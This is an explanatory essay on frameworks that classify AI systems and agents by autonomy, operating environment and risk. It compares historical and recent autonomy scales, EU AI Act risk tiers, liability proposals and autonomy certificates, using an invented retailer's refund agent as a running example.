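# Classifying AI systems by autonomy, environment and risk: what the frameworks are for and whether they change practice

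## What is a risk classification framework for AI systems?

A risk classification framework for AI systems is a set of categories with criteria for placing a system in one of them. Companies, regulators and standards bodies write these frameworks to sort AI systems by how independently they act, where they act and how much harm they could do. The result is usually a short label, such as "level 3" or "high risk". People who did not build the system can use the label to decide who will supervise it or whether it may go into service.

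Many recent frameworks concern AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several actions through tools or other systems. To complete one request, it might search a database, fill in a form and send an email. Definitions vary. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. People also apply the word both to a program that only calls a tool and to one that adapts its behaviour over time. A department that does not think of its software as an agent is unlikely to submit it for classification under a policy for agents.

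An invented example will help to keep the terms apart. Suppose an online retailer runs an AI agent that reads order records, handles 2,000 refund requests a day and can issue payments through a live payment system.

### Autonomy, capability and the other basic terms

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a job that a person used to do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines it in much the same way. Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person deciding or approving. A simple script that pays a refund whenever the warehouse scans a returned parcel automates a clerk's whole job, but it decides nothing because a programmer settled every case in advance. The refund agent also replaces the clerk, but it takes over the clerk's discretion too, because it reads a customer's complaint and judges whether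 the complaint deserves a refund.

*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction between automation and autonomy. Automation concerns who does what, and autonomy concerns how much freedom the machine has in doing it. A self-driving car automates driving completely, but it has little autonomy in this sense if the same information always leads it to the same output. It has more if it learns and connects to other systems.

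*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy differently, as how far the developer designed an agent to operate without its user. The paper gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator and does sums in the background all day without supervision. It rates this agent's autonomy as high, although the agent has almost no freedom in what it does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), considers both the latitude in an agent's instructions and the involvement of people. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the retailer's simple refund script and still disagree about its autonomy, if one followed Simmler and Frischknecht and the other followed Feng and colleagues.

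Capability is what a system is technically able to do, and authority is what an organisation permits it to do. The refund agent may be able to pay out any sum the payment system accepts, but the retailer permits it to pay no more than €50. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare this to ordinary employment, where someone can be able to do a task and still need approval. The paper comes from ExxonMobil and describes two systems that the company deliberately runs one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It could carry out the whole repair from a general instruction, but a person approves the consequential steps because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision,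 but the company allows it only to advise because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say the two systems demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they leave evaluating it to future work, so the cases illustrate the method but do not test whether it reduces harm.

Researchers disagree about whether low capability should limit autonomy. Zheng and colleagues set a limit on permissions for each grade of capability, and a simple model that only returns results when called may not go above the lowest grade of permission. They also write that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tight scope, which fits poorly with that limit. Feng and colleagues would let a weak agent run alone if the task is simple and well defined. Terms also vary. IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for an agent's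 action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, so a reader who meets either word in a policy has to check which meaning is intended.

The operating environment is the setting in which a system acts, including the systems, data and people it can affect. If the retailer's refund agent chooses the wrong recipient, it sends that person real money when connected to the live payment system, but moves no money when connected to a test copy with the same permissions. IMDA distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox (a closed area from which they cannot affect any other system) from agents that can reach an organisation's internal systems or outside services. It also separates permission to read data from permission to change it. The environment also affects reversibility, which is how completely and easily someone can undo the effects of an action. Zheng and colleagues contrast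 a coding agent, whose changes to a repository a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process.

A safeguard is a measure that reduces risk, whether a law requires it or an organisation chooses it. Safeguards affect the quantities defined above in different ways. Requiring a clerk to approve every refund over €50 lowers the agent's autonomy, while removing the agent's access to the payment system lowers its authority. A log of every payment lowers neither, but it lets the retailer find mistakes afterwards. Human oversight is a safeguard that people carry out by approving, monitoring, correcting or stopping a system. A clerk who approves each refund is "in the loop", and one who watches the payments and can intervene is "on the loop". If no clerk does either, people are "out of the loop".

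None of these terms measures risk, which the EU's AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Volume also matters, because if the refund agent wrongly paid one request in a hundred, it would make 20 wrong payments a day. A risk tier is a category of overall risk to which an organisation or a law attaches duties. Autonomy alone does not determine the tier. An agent that sends thank-you notes to the retailer's customers could work with as little supervision as the refund agent and still belong in a lower tier, because a badly worded note would do the retailer very little harm.

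### From undersea robots to AI agents

Graded scales of this kind are almost fifty years old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale for dividing the work between the operator and the computer. Other researchers followed with scales of four levels or of more than ten. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, classified automation by type as well as level, as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, applied the idea to cars in January 2014 with its J3016 standard, whose six levels run from no automation to full automation. SAE revised the standard in 2018 and 2021. The levels also appear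 in an international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ISO now lists as due for revision.

Scales for AI agents appeared in 2025 and 2026. Feng and colleagues based theirs on the role left to the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only monitors it. Singapore launched the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), called it the world's first governance framework specifically for AI agents that plan, reason and act autonomously. IMDA published a revision in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The ExxonMobil paper followed in July, as did *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's in-house agents into risk tiers. Sheridan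 and Verplank wrote for engineers designing a control system, but the 2026 documents are also for managers who have to decide what to permit.

An autonomy level is a step on one ordered scale, so "a level 2 system" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the scale. At level 2 of the driving scale, the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while a human driver watches the road. At level 2 of ExxonMobil's scale of permitted autonomy, the agent may only give advice, and a person performs every action.

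### Three kinds of framework

The documents in this history do different jobs, and it helps to sort them into descriptive scales, scored assessments and legal categories.

A descriptive scale records how autonomous a system is, or how much of a task it performs. J3016 is the best-known example. SAE International's summary of the 2014 edition, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal" and adds that one vehicle can operate at different levels, depending on which features the driver has switched on. The same holds for software. Zheng and colleagues grade the sensor-data system higher than any of the specialised agents inside it, because the agents together can pursue a goal that none of them could pursue alone. A classification should therefore cover the whole system as an organisation has set it up, including its tools and permissions,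 and not just the language model inside it. A descriptive scale would label the refund agent by how much it does without a clerk, and the label would be the same whether it paid out €5 or €5,000 at a time.

A scored assessment is used to judge how risky a system is. An assessor answers set questions about the system, such as what data it can reach and whether anyone can reverse its actions, and a rule turns the answers into a tier. Autonomy is normally one of the inputs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for example, adopts the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues and prescribes stricter controls at higher levels. For the refund agent, the difference between €5 and €5,000 would matter in this kind of assessment.

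Legal categories determine which duties apply. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as prohibiting AI systems with unacceptable risk, setting mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and setting none for minimal-risk systems. Legislators based these categories largely on what a system is for and who uses it. A lawyer classifying the refund agent would start by looking for its purpose in the Act's lists, and a high position on an autonomy scale would not by itself make it high-risk.

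These kinds overlap in practice. The ExxonMobil framework combines a descriptive scale of capability with a risk questionnaire, and its scale of permitted autonomy includes rules about supervision. Mistaking one kind for another causes problems, for example when someone reads a driving level as a safety grade. A level 4 car needs less from its driver than a level 2 car, but SAE's definitions don't include an accident rate for either level.

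### How a class leads to an action

Assigning an AI system to a risk class changes how it is used only if a rule ties the class to an action and someone enforces the rule. If the retailer's risk team just enters the refund agent in a register as "high risk", the agent keeps paying refunds exactly as before. The label has an effect if, for example, a clerk must approve every payment above €200 that a high-risk system makes, and the retailer either gives clerks the time to do so or programs the payment system to hold those payments until they are approved.

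J3016 classifies driving automation systems without placing obligations on anyone. SAE International (2021) still lists being "descriptive and informative rather than normative" among its guiding principles. But *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) also says that people who draft laws and regulations can use the levels to answer questions of scope. For example, a legislature could write that a certain duty applies from level 3 upwards. The duty would then come from the statute, and the levels would only define which systems it covers.

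Zheng and colleagues build this connection into their procedure. Reviewers first grade what a system can do, which caps the autonomy they may grant. They then use the company's existing questionnaire for its other AI projects to judge whether the risk is acceptable at a proposed level of autonomy. If it isn't, they consider lower levels, down to the one at which the agent acts only when a person calls it. If the risk is still too high, the company must redesign the system before deploying it. Every outcome is an instruction, but the paper has no data on whether staff at a large company follow such instructions.

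Obligations under the AI Act grow with the assessed risk, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that this gives the companies that supply and use AI systems an incentive to seek a lower classification. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses its method of measuring risk, or adjusts the features that the method measures, so that the system is rated lower than it should be. They base this argument on incentives and the wording of the Act, and do not document a case. The manager of the fictional retailer's refund team would likewise have a good reason to argue for "medium" if "high risk" meant that clerks had to check several hundred refunds a day.

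## What is a shared classification meant to do inside an organisation?

Supporters say that classifying AI systems gives a company's engineers, lawyers, risk staff and managers a common vocabulary, matches safeguards to risk, settles who may approve a system, guides staffing and training, and shows who is responsible when a system causes harm. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a retailer might get every department to use the same terms and still let anyone put an agent into service. Most of the evidence so far is about the problems that people hope classification will solve, and much less is about whether it solves them.

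### A common vocabulary

Departments often describe the same system in different terms. A classification gives them one label, with written criteria that everyone can read. To test this, the retailer could tell an engineer, a lawyer and a risk officer only its refund agent's class, then ask each separately what the agent may do without a clerk. If the scheme worked, their answers would match each other and the agent's actual settings, and would match better than before the retailer adopted the scheme.

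Military research offers the best evidence that specialists misunderstand each other. Hooper, Duffy and colleagues (2015), in *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog between Autonomous Agent Developers and Human-Machine Interface Designers*, report on work for the US Air Force with people who build autonomous agents and people who design the screens and controls for operating them. The two groups rarely used the same terms, and when they did, they meant different things by them. Some authors, for example, used "observability" for insight into how a system reaches its judgements. Hooper and colleagues call that "transparency" and use "observability" for seeing what the system is doing. A designer who asked for observability might get a display of a vehicle's position when she wanted an explanation of its route.

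Their remedy grades an agent from "none" to "complete" or "high" on four qualities: observability, transparency, agility (how well and how quickly the agent responds to new inputs) and directability (how far someone can steer it towards a chosen result). In their example, a ground vehicle's software calculates every shortest route at startup. It then answers quickly, but it cannot respond to a blocked road or pass through a place that the operator picks, so it scores "none" for agility and directability. The designers can ask for more of those two qualities without changing what they ask for on the other two, and the developer responds by switching to a method that calculates each route on request.

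In their other example, developers built a collision-avoidance agent for unmanned aircraft on the assumption that no operator would need to adjust it. The Air Force's research laboratory later wanted operators to be able to change settings such as the minimum distance from other aircraft, but by then this was difficult and slow to add. Hooper and colleagues believe their taxonomy would have revealed this need earlier. They did not compare projects with and without it, and their evidence of conflicting vocabularies comes from a literature review and their own research programme. They make a good case that the problem exists between two technical groups, but they say little about lawyers and managers.

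There is less evidence about companies that use AI agents. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) that the loose use of "AI agent" makes it hard to explain a company's systems to boards, regulators and insurers. He estimates that most organisations deploying agents have no formal scheme for autonomy levels and decide case by case how much autonomy to allow. This is an informed guess, based on conversations with practitioners and unnamed industry surveys. He also says he is unsure whether a new scheme is worth developing.

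### Agreeing on a label but not on its meaning

People can use a shared label without understanding it in the same way, and this is sometimes useful. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how people with different concerns cooperated without first agreeing about everything. Their case was the early decades of a zoology museum at the University of California, Berkeley. *Boundary Objects*, a university summary of the case, lists the people the museum depended on, including its director, its main patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers. Part of Star and Griesemer's explanation was the boundary object, something that several groups use together while understanding it differently. A preserved animal could be something to sell for a trapper and a scientific record for the director. The museum needed standard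 methods as well as shared objects, as the reference entry *Boundary Object* explains.

A risk class can work in the same way. An engineer might read "high risk" in the retailer's register as access to live payments, a lawyer as possible legal duties, and a finance manager as extra wages. These different readings cause no trouble as long as each person takes the right action.

But Susan Leigh Star later warned, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), that many people who borrowed the idea had kept only this flexibility of meaning. They neglected how groups organise information and work around the object, and how those groups move between a loose common version and more precise local ones. The retailer's payments team, for instance, might turn a loosely worded class such as "acts within limits" into a cap of €50 per refund, and later raise it to €500. If the team does not report the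 change, the lawyer will keep relying on the €50 cap.

Research on risk maps shows why a label can be popular even when it is imprecise. A risk map is a grid with the likelihood of each risk on one axis and its severity on the other, usually with green, amber and red zones. Critics say these maps can rank risks misleadingly. Silvia Jordan, an accounting researcher, argues in *Risk&Regulation* (2012) that managers like them partly because the colours give an instant overview and put financial, technical and reputational risks on one sheet. Managers can also move the borders between the colours, so the map looks like a calculation but leaves room for judgement. She adds that people use the maps to reassure one another and keep a project moving, since a project with nothing in the red zone seems to be on track.

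In *Performing risk and the project* (2013), Jordan, Jørgensen and Mitterhofer studied risk maps used where firms cooperate in the Norwegian oil industry, and described the maps as "mediating instruments". In *The interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices* (2018), they argued that such grids appeal to users in different disciplines and connect specialist language with everyday language. This helps to explain why organisations adopt risk maps, but a tool that brings people together doesn't necessarily reduce harm.

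The reassurance can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two of the retailer's managers both put the refund agent in the amber zone. One is thinking of 20 wrong payments a day averaging €10, or €73,000 a year. The other is thinking of a fraudster who, about once a year, tricks the agent into paying 1,460 false claims of €50 in a single night, which also comes to €73,000. They agree on the colour and even the expected loss, but everyday mistakes call for clerks to check a sample of payments, while the fraud calls for a limit on how many payments the agent can make in an hour.

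Hooper and colleagues saw the same difficulty in their own levels. One person may call an agent completely transparent because he knows it will avoid obstacles, while another may expect to see the algorithm it uses. Disputes can also go unrecorded. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies*, a case study that followed a very large project over time, found that the risk framework and the consultants who applied it determined what counted as a risk. Some uncertainties were left out after people disagreed about them. A manager who read only the finished list would see risks that everyone seemed to accept. To find hidden disagreement, a company can ask each department what it will do because of a label, rather than whether it accepts the label.

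### Matching safeguards to risk

If a company attaches a set of safeguards to each class, its staff can spend most of their effort on the systems that could do the most harm. If this worked, simple agents would enter service sooner without causing more incidents, and riskier agents would cause fewer or smaller losses than they did when every agent followed the same rules. The company would have to measure both results, because dropping useful checks could also speed up simple agents.

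Shiva Varma, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, says that companies treat agents as either locked down or fully trusted (Gartner, 2026). According to Gartner, uniform rules can be too strict for simple agents, which slows delivery and encourages staff to build agents outside official channels, or too loose for more autonomous agents, which increases security and compliance risks. Channel Dive, a trade news site, quotes Varma as saying that many organisations have either no governance for agents or a blanket policy, though neither source gives a figure.

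Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents. Its press release gives no data or method for the figure, and Gartner sells advice to companies that face this problem. Even if the forecast came true, it would not prove that uniform rules were to blame, since companies also withdraw agents that work badly or cost too much. A demotion can also be a sign that a scheme is working, as it would be if the refund agent made a run of wrong payments and the retailer started requiring a clerk's approval again.

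Gartner's remedy has four levels. At level 1, an agent can only read data and needs light safeguards, such as limited access and usage logs. At level 2, it can also draft or recommend, but a person carries out the action. At level 3, it can act, but only after a person approves each action. At level 4, it acts alone within set limits, and the company needs continuous monitoring, a quick way to reverse actions and automatic stops.

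These levels track autonomy and access rather than harm, so the retailer's thank-you-note agent would get the same strict safeguards as its refund agent if both acted without human approval. To address this, Reavis suggests combining the autonomy level with the kind of action, so that an agent that handles money would need extra safeguards at every level. ExxonMobil likewise uses a risk questionnaire alongside its autonomy scale.

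### Approval, staffing and training

A classification can also settle who may approve a system for use. In Reavis's proposal, a business owner could approve an agent that asks permission for every action. An agent that carries out a whole plan after one approval would need sign-off from a manager and the security team, and one that makes its own decisions within limits would go to a formal review board. Senior executives would have to accept the risk in writing before an agent worked with minimal supervision. Reviews would become more frequent as autonomy increased, from once a year for the agent that always asks permission to once a week for the one with minimal supervision.

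Reavis expects this ladder to make people justify greater autonomy to more senior colleagues. If it worked, every agent in service would have approval from someone of the right rank, and reviewers would sometimes refuse a request or grant less autonomy than the team wanted. A board that approved every request unchanged would add little but delay. Like legal duties, the ladder also gives teams a reason to seek a lower classification for their agents.

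Approval has little effect if the agent can exceed what people approved. Reavis gives the example of an agent that is restricted to test systems by policy but still has access to live ones. He argues that a written rule is not enough and that software should enforce the limit. For the refund agent, the payment system would reject any refund above €50, whatever the agent decided.

The class can guide staffing because it describes what people have to do. People who work with an advisory agent need to judge its suggestions, while those who supervise an autonomous agent need to notice unusual patterns in its logs. Gartner recommends training users of advisory agents in how far to rely on them, because a wrong suggestion can influence the person making the final decision. It also warns that people who approve every action may stop checking properly when they are tired or short of time. If a company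 used its classes this way, its rotas and training records would differ from one class to another. It could also plant a few errors and see whether trained reviewers caught more of them than untrained ones.

Neither Gartner nor Reavis says how many people each level needs, and the level alone isn't enough to work it out. An agent that proposes 20 refunds a day and one that proposes 2,000 have the same autonomy level if clerks approve every refund. At one minute per refund, the first requires 20 minutes of review a day and the second more than 33 hours, so an organisation also needs to know the volume and the time per case to calculate staffing.

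### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman and colleagues propose using autonomy levels to help decide who pays for damage caused by AI agents. Their policy brief for the European think tank Interface, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), describes five levels, from agents that perform narrow tasks under close control to agents that pursue open-ended goals with little human involvement. As a user loses control over what the agent does, more of the liability would move to the developer.

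They take the idea from British law on self-driving vehicles. As they describe it, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives itself, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answerable instead. Under a 2018 Act, which covers civil claims, insurers compensate the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

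For AI agents, the levels would mainly help courts apply the law of negligence, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care. A court could consider what a user or developer could control at a given level and whether they used that control well. The levels might also show where strict liability is suitable, which means that someone pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Interface considers this unlikely for levels 1 to 3, possible for level 5, and dependent at level 4 on checks such as approval for transactions. If the proposal worked, people harmed by agents would be compensated sooner, with fewer disputes about who was responsible. Developers would also have a reason to build in approval steps, activity logs and emergency stops.

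Soder, Smakman and colleagues acknowledge several of the proposal's important gaps. When they wrote in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the British approach worked. The 2024 Act also requires official authorisation before a vehicle goes into service, and no similar system existed for AI agents. Soder and colleagues want users to keep a duty to choose and supervise agents with care, because a user who expected the developer to pay might carelessly choose a very autonomous agent. There is also no agreed way to measure the levels, and the original workshop paper, *Levels of Autonomy*, calls its taxonomy "preliminary".

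The brief is also inconsistent about level 3. Its summary says that responsibility starts to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, but the main text leaves it with the user up to level 3. A company with a level 3 agent could not tell who would pay. The brief counts anyone who shapes what the agent can do as a developer, so a retailer that bought a refund agent and chose its tools and limits might be both a user and a developer. The levels would not settle which department was responsible either, so the retailer would still have to name an owner for the agent.

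### A standard scheme or a local one?

A standard scheme helps most when a label has to travel between organisations. If the retailer bought agents from three suppliers, it could compare them more easily if all three used the same levels, and so could its insurer or a regulator. Reavis points to the driving scale as a model, because carmakers, insurers and regulators all know what a level 2 car does. The published scales for AI agents do not yet allow this. Gartner and Reavis give different numbers to the same arrangement:

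| How the work is divided | Gartner's level | Reavis's level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent advises and a person carries out the action | 2 | 0 |
| A person approves each action before the agent carries it out | 3 | 1 |
| A person approves a plan and the agent carries out all of it | No exact match | 2 |
| The agent acts alone within set limits | 4 | 3 |

A supplier that calls its refund agent "level 3" could mean that a clerk approves every refund or that the agent pays refunds without approval.

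A local scheme can use the organisation's own tasks and limits. ORNL's *Autonomy* describes one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The laboratory adapted the six driving levels into a scale of teamwork between people and machines, from a script that a person fully controls to a machine that works alone. It also provides software that converts levels from another project's scale into its own. Such conversion helps only where the levels correspond, and the third row of the table shows that they sometimes don't.

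A scheme that tries to suit everyone can become too vague to use. Anette Mikes, a business researcher writing in *Risk&Regulation*, makes this criticism of general risk management guidelines. She cites John Adams, who counted words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "acceptable" in ISO 31000, an international standard, and found about four on every page. He concluded that readers could make it mean whatever they liked. Hooper and colleagues found that context matters even for a narrow technical scale, because an agent that counts as highly agile in one setting may not in another.

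Reavis leaves open whether each industry needs its own scheme, and neither he nor Mikes compares organisations that use a standard scheme with organisations that use their own. The better choice probably depends on who reads the label. A laboratory that builds and uses its own tools loses little by having a private scale, but a retailer that buys agents from outside needs terms that its suppliers also use. The retailer could combine the two by giving each agent a level from a named, published scale and writing its own limits beside it. With an entry such as "Reavis level 3: refunds up to €50, no more than 200 an hour", an insurer could compare the agent with others and a clerk could see when to step in.

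## What do levels of autonomy measure?

A level of autonomy can indicate who makes a decision, who carries it out, who takes over when something fails, or how much a person still has to do. The main scales differ in which of these they measure, and most combine several into one number.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In the undersea work that Sheridan and Verplank studied, control could pass between person and computer several times in one job. After teaching an arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator of one experimental system could save the routine and run it later by pressing a button. The operator could take back control immediately by pulling on the control stick. Engineers therefore needed a way to describe the arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic operation.

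In the form that Parasuraman and colleagues gave the scale in 2000, its ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
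7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if she asks.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

From level 2 to level 4, the computer gives the person fewer and fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a clerk goes to lunch while the retailer's refund agent is working, customers wait for their money at level 5, but at level 6 the agent pays them all. From level 7 to level 9, the person can no longer stop the action in advance, and the levels differ only in what she learns about it.

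The order of the levels makes sense, but the steps between them are not equal amounts of the same thing. Moving from level 8 to 9 changes the reporting, while moving from 5 to 6 changes who must act to prevent a mistake. It therefore makes little sense to call a level 8 system twice as autonomous as a level 4 system. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

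### A separate level for each function

The ten levels mainly describe how a person and a computer choose an action and carry it out. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For a refund, these would be fetching the order record and the complaint, working out whether the complaint is plausible, choosing to pay or refuse, and sending the money. A system can have a different level for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose these levels carefully, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give operators new coordination tasks.

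Two programs can have the same average autonomy score even though they automate different functions. Suppose the four functions are collecting information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and each scores 0 if a person does it and 3 if the machine does. An imaginary fraud program collects order records and scores each refund claim for signs of fraud, then leaves the decision and the payment to a clerk. It scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. With an imaginary payment program, the clerk reads the complaint, works out what went wrong and enters a code, and the program chooses the refund from a table and pays it. It scores 0, 0, 3 and 3. Both programs average 1.5, but a clerk may notice the fraud program's mistake before paying a claim, while the payment program can send out the wrong refund before anyone checks it.

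### The driving levels

SAE's J3016 standard for cars sorts driving automation into levels by what the human and the system each do. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) identify three things that separate these levels. The first is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination. The second is the fallback, meaning who keeps driving or brings the car to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches its limits. The third is the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as certain roads or weather.

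| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

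Up to level 2, each step gives the system more control of the car's movement. At level 3 the system also watches the road, at level 4 it handles its own failures, and at level 5 it has no limits on where it can drive. The levels rank cars by how little they need a human driver, not by how much driving they can do, so a level 4 shuttle that only circles one car park ranks above a level 3 car that can handle motorways across a country.

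### Two scales for AI agents

Driving is one job, and engineers broadly agree on its parts. An AI agent might both handle refunds and write code, so a scale for agents needs to count something other than the parts of a single job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels by counting tasks. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and call whoever directs the agent its principal. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role the design leaves to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent.

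| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system can do alone | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because it acts only as the principal dictates | No such level |
| 1 | One task, while the principal directly oversees the rest | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | A range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part |
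| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Consultant: gives advice and preferences, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with the principal's oversight outside them | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Observer: can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, on the left, comes from the driving levels, but its numbers mean different things. At level 3 of J3016, the car does all the driving within its limits and the driver takes over when asked, whereas at level 3 of their scale, the principal makes critical decisions as a normal part of the work.

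Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the scale by rating four systems. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at level 3, and Waymo's self-driving car at level 4. AlphaGo chooses every move without help, but it gets a 3 because people start and end its games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. If the job were only to play Go, AlphaGo would do all of it and fit level 4. An assessor therefore has to decide what the job includes before judging whether a system does "most" or "all" of it.

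Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for level 1 agents. For level 4 agents, they suggest continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. They consider level 5 undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are very limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with the same agent and the same request, from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. As an operator, she decides what to read and which data to download, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she clicks a button. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, assigns it the reading and does the data analysis herself. As a consultant, she comments on the agent's plan and findings, and can pause the agent but cannot take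 over its work. As an approver, she might supply a password or confirm the report's format. As an observer, she can follow an activity log until the report arrives, and her only control is an emergency switch.

The difference between the user's roles as consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) can be small. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it. The names can also mislead, because an earlier scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, described by Lassiter and Bent, uses some of the same words for the AI system's role. The AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3 on that scale, whereas the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

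### Is autonomy a design choice?

In the economics report example, the agent's model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, separately from its capabilities and environment. They outline the five versions but don't build them, so the example shows that the idea is coherent, but not whether a real agent would keep to its level.

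The argument is strongest when a developer wants to lower autonomy. If the payment system holds the money until a clerk approves, the refund agent has to wait, however capable it is. ExxonMobil likewise allows its systems to do less than they can.

The retailer could also give a weak agent more autonomy by removing the approval step. The agent would then have high autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition, even if it got many refunds wrong. This would be a bad decision, but it is consistent with the claim that autonomy and capability can vary separately.

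The argument that autonomy is a design choice is harder to make for levels 3 and 4, where an agent has to involve the user at the right moments and recognising those moments can take skill. Feng and colleagues list as open questions how an agent knows when to consult someone and which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the retailer programs the payment system to hold every refund above €50, the agent needs no skill to comply. But if the retailer tells the agent to ask about "suspicious claims", an agent that judges claims poorly will rarely ask, and will in practice work with more autonomy than its designers intended. The level is fully a design choice only when something other than the agent's judgement triggers the request for approval.

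Other researchers connect autonomy and capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe what a system *can* do alone. A retailer's agent that could pay refunds by itself, but is set up to always wait for approval, would be at level 4 if rated on its ability and at level 3 if rated on its setup. According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues expect agents to reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities improve.

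Feng and colleagues propose a test for autonomy, called an assisted evaluation, that also depends on the agent's capability. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives it more help in each round, starting with simple approvals and rejections and then advice, until it passes. The help it needed determines its level. An agent at level 1 could take five rounds to test, so Feng and colleagues suggest that testers start from the level they expect and adjust from there.

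Suppose the refund agent judges 90% of test claims correctly on its own and 97% when a clerk can reject its proposals. The agent is at level 5 if the pass mark is 85% but at level 4 if the pass mark is 95%, even though its design is the same. The test measures how much help an agent needs to reach the pass mark, which may differ from how much help its designers made it ask for.

### Autonomy certificates

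Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would be digital documents stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The issuer would be independent of the developer and could be a government agency, a company or a non-profit organisation. They name the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR as possible issuers.

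To get a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own tests, then either grant the certificate or explain what was wrong and ask for a new version. The certificate would stay with the agent's data, where other developers and agents could read it. A new tool or environment would invalidate it, and the developer would have to apply again, though the issuer could handle minor changes more quickly.

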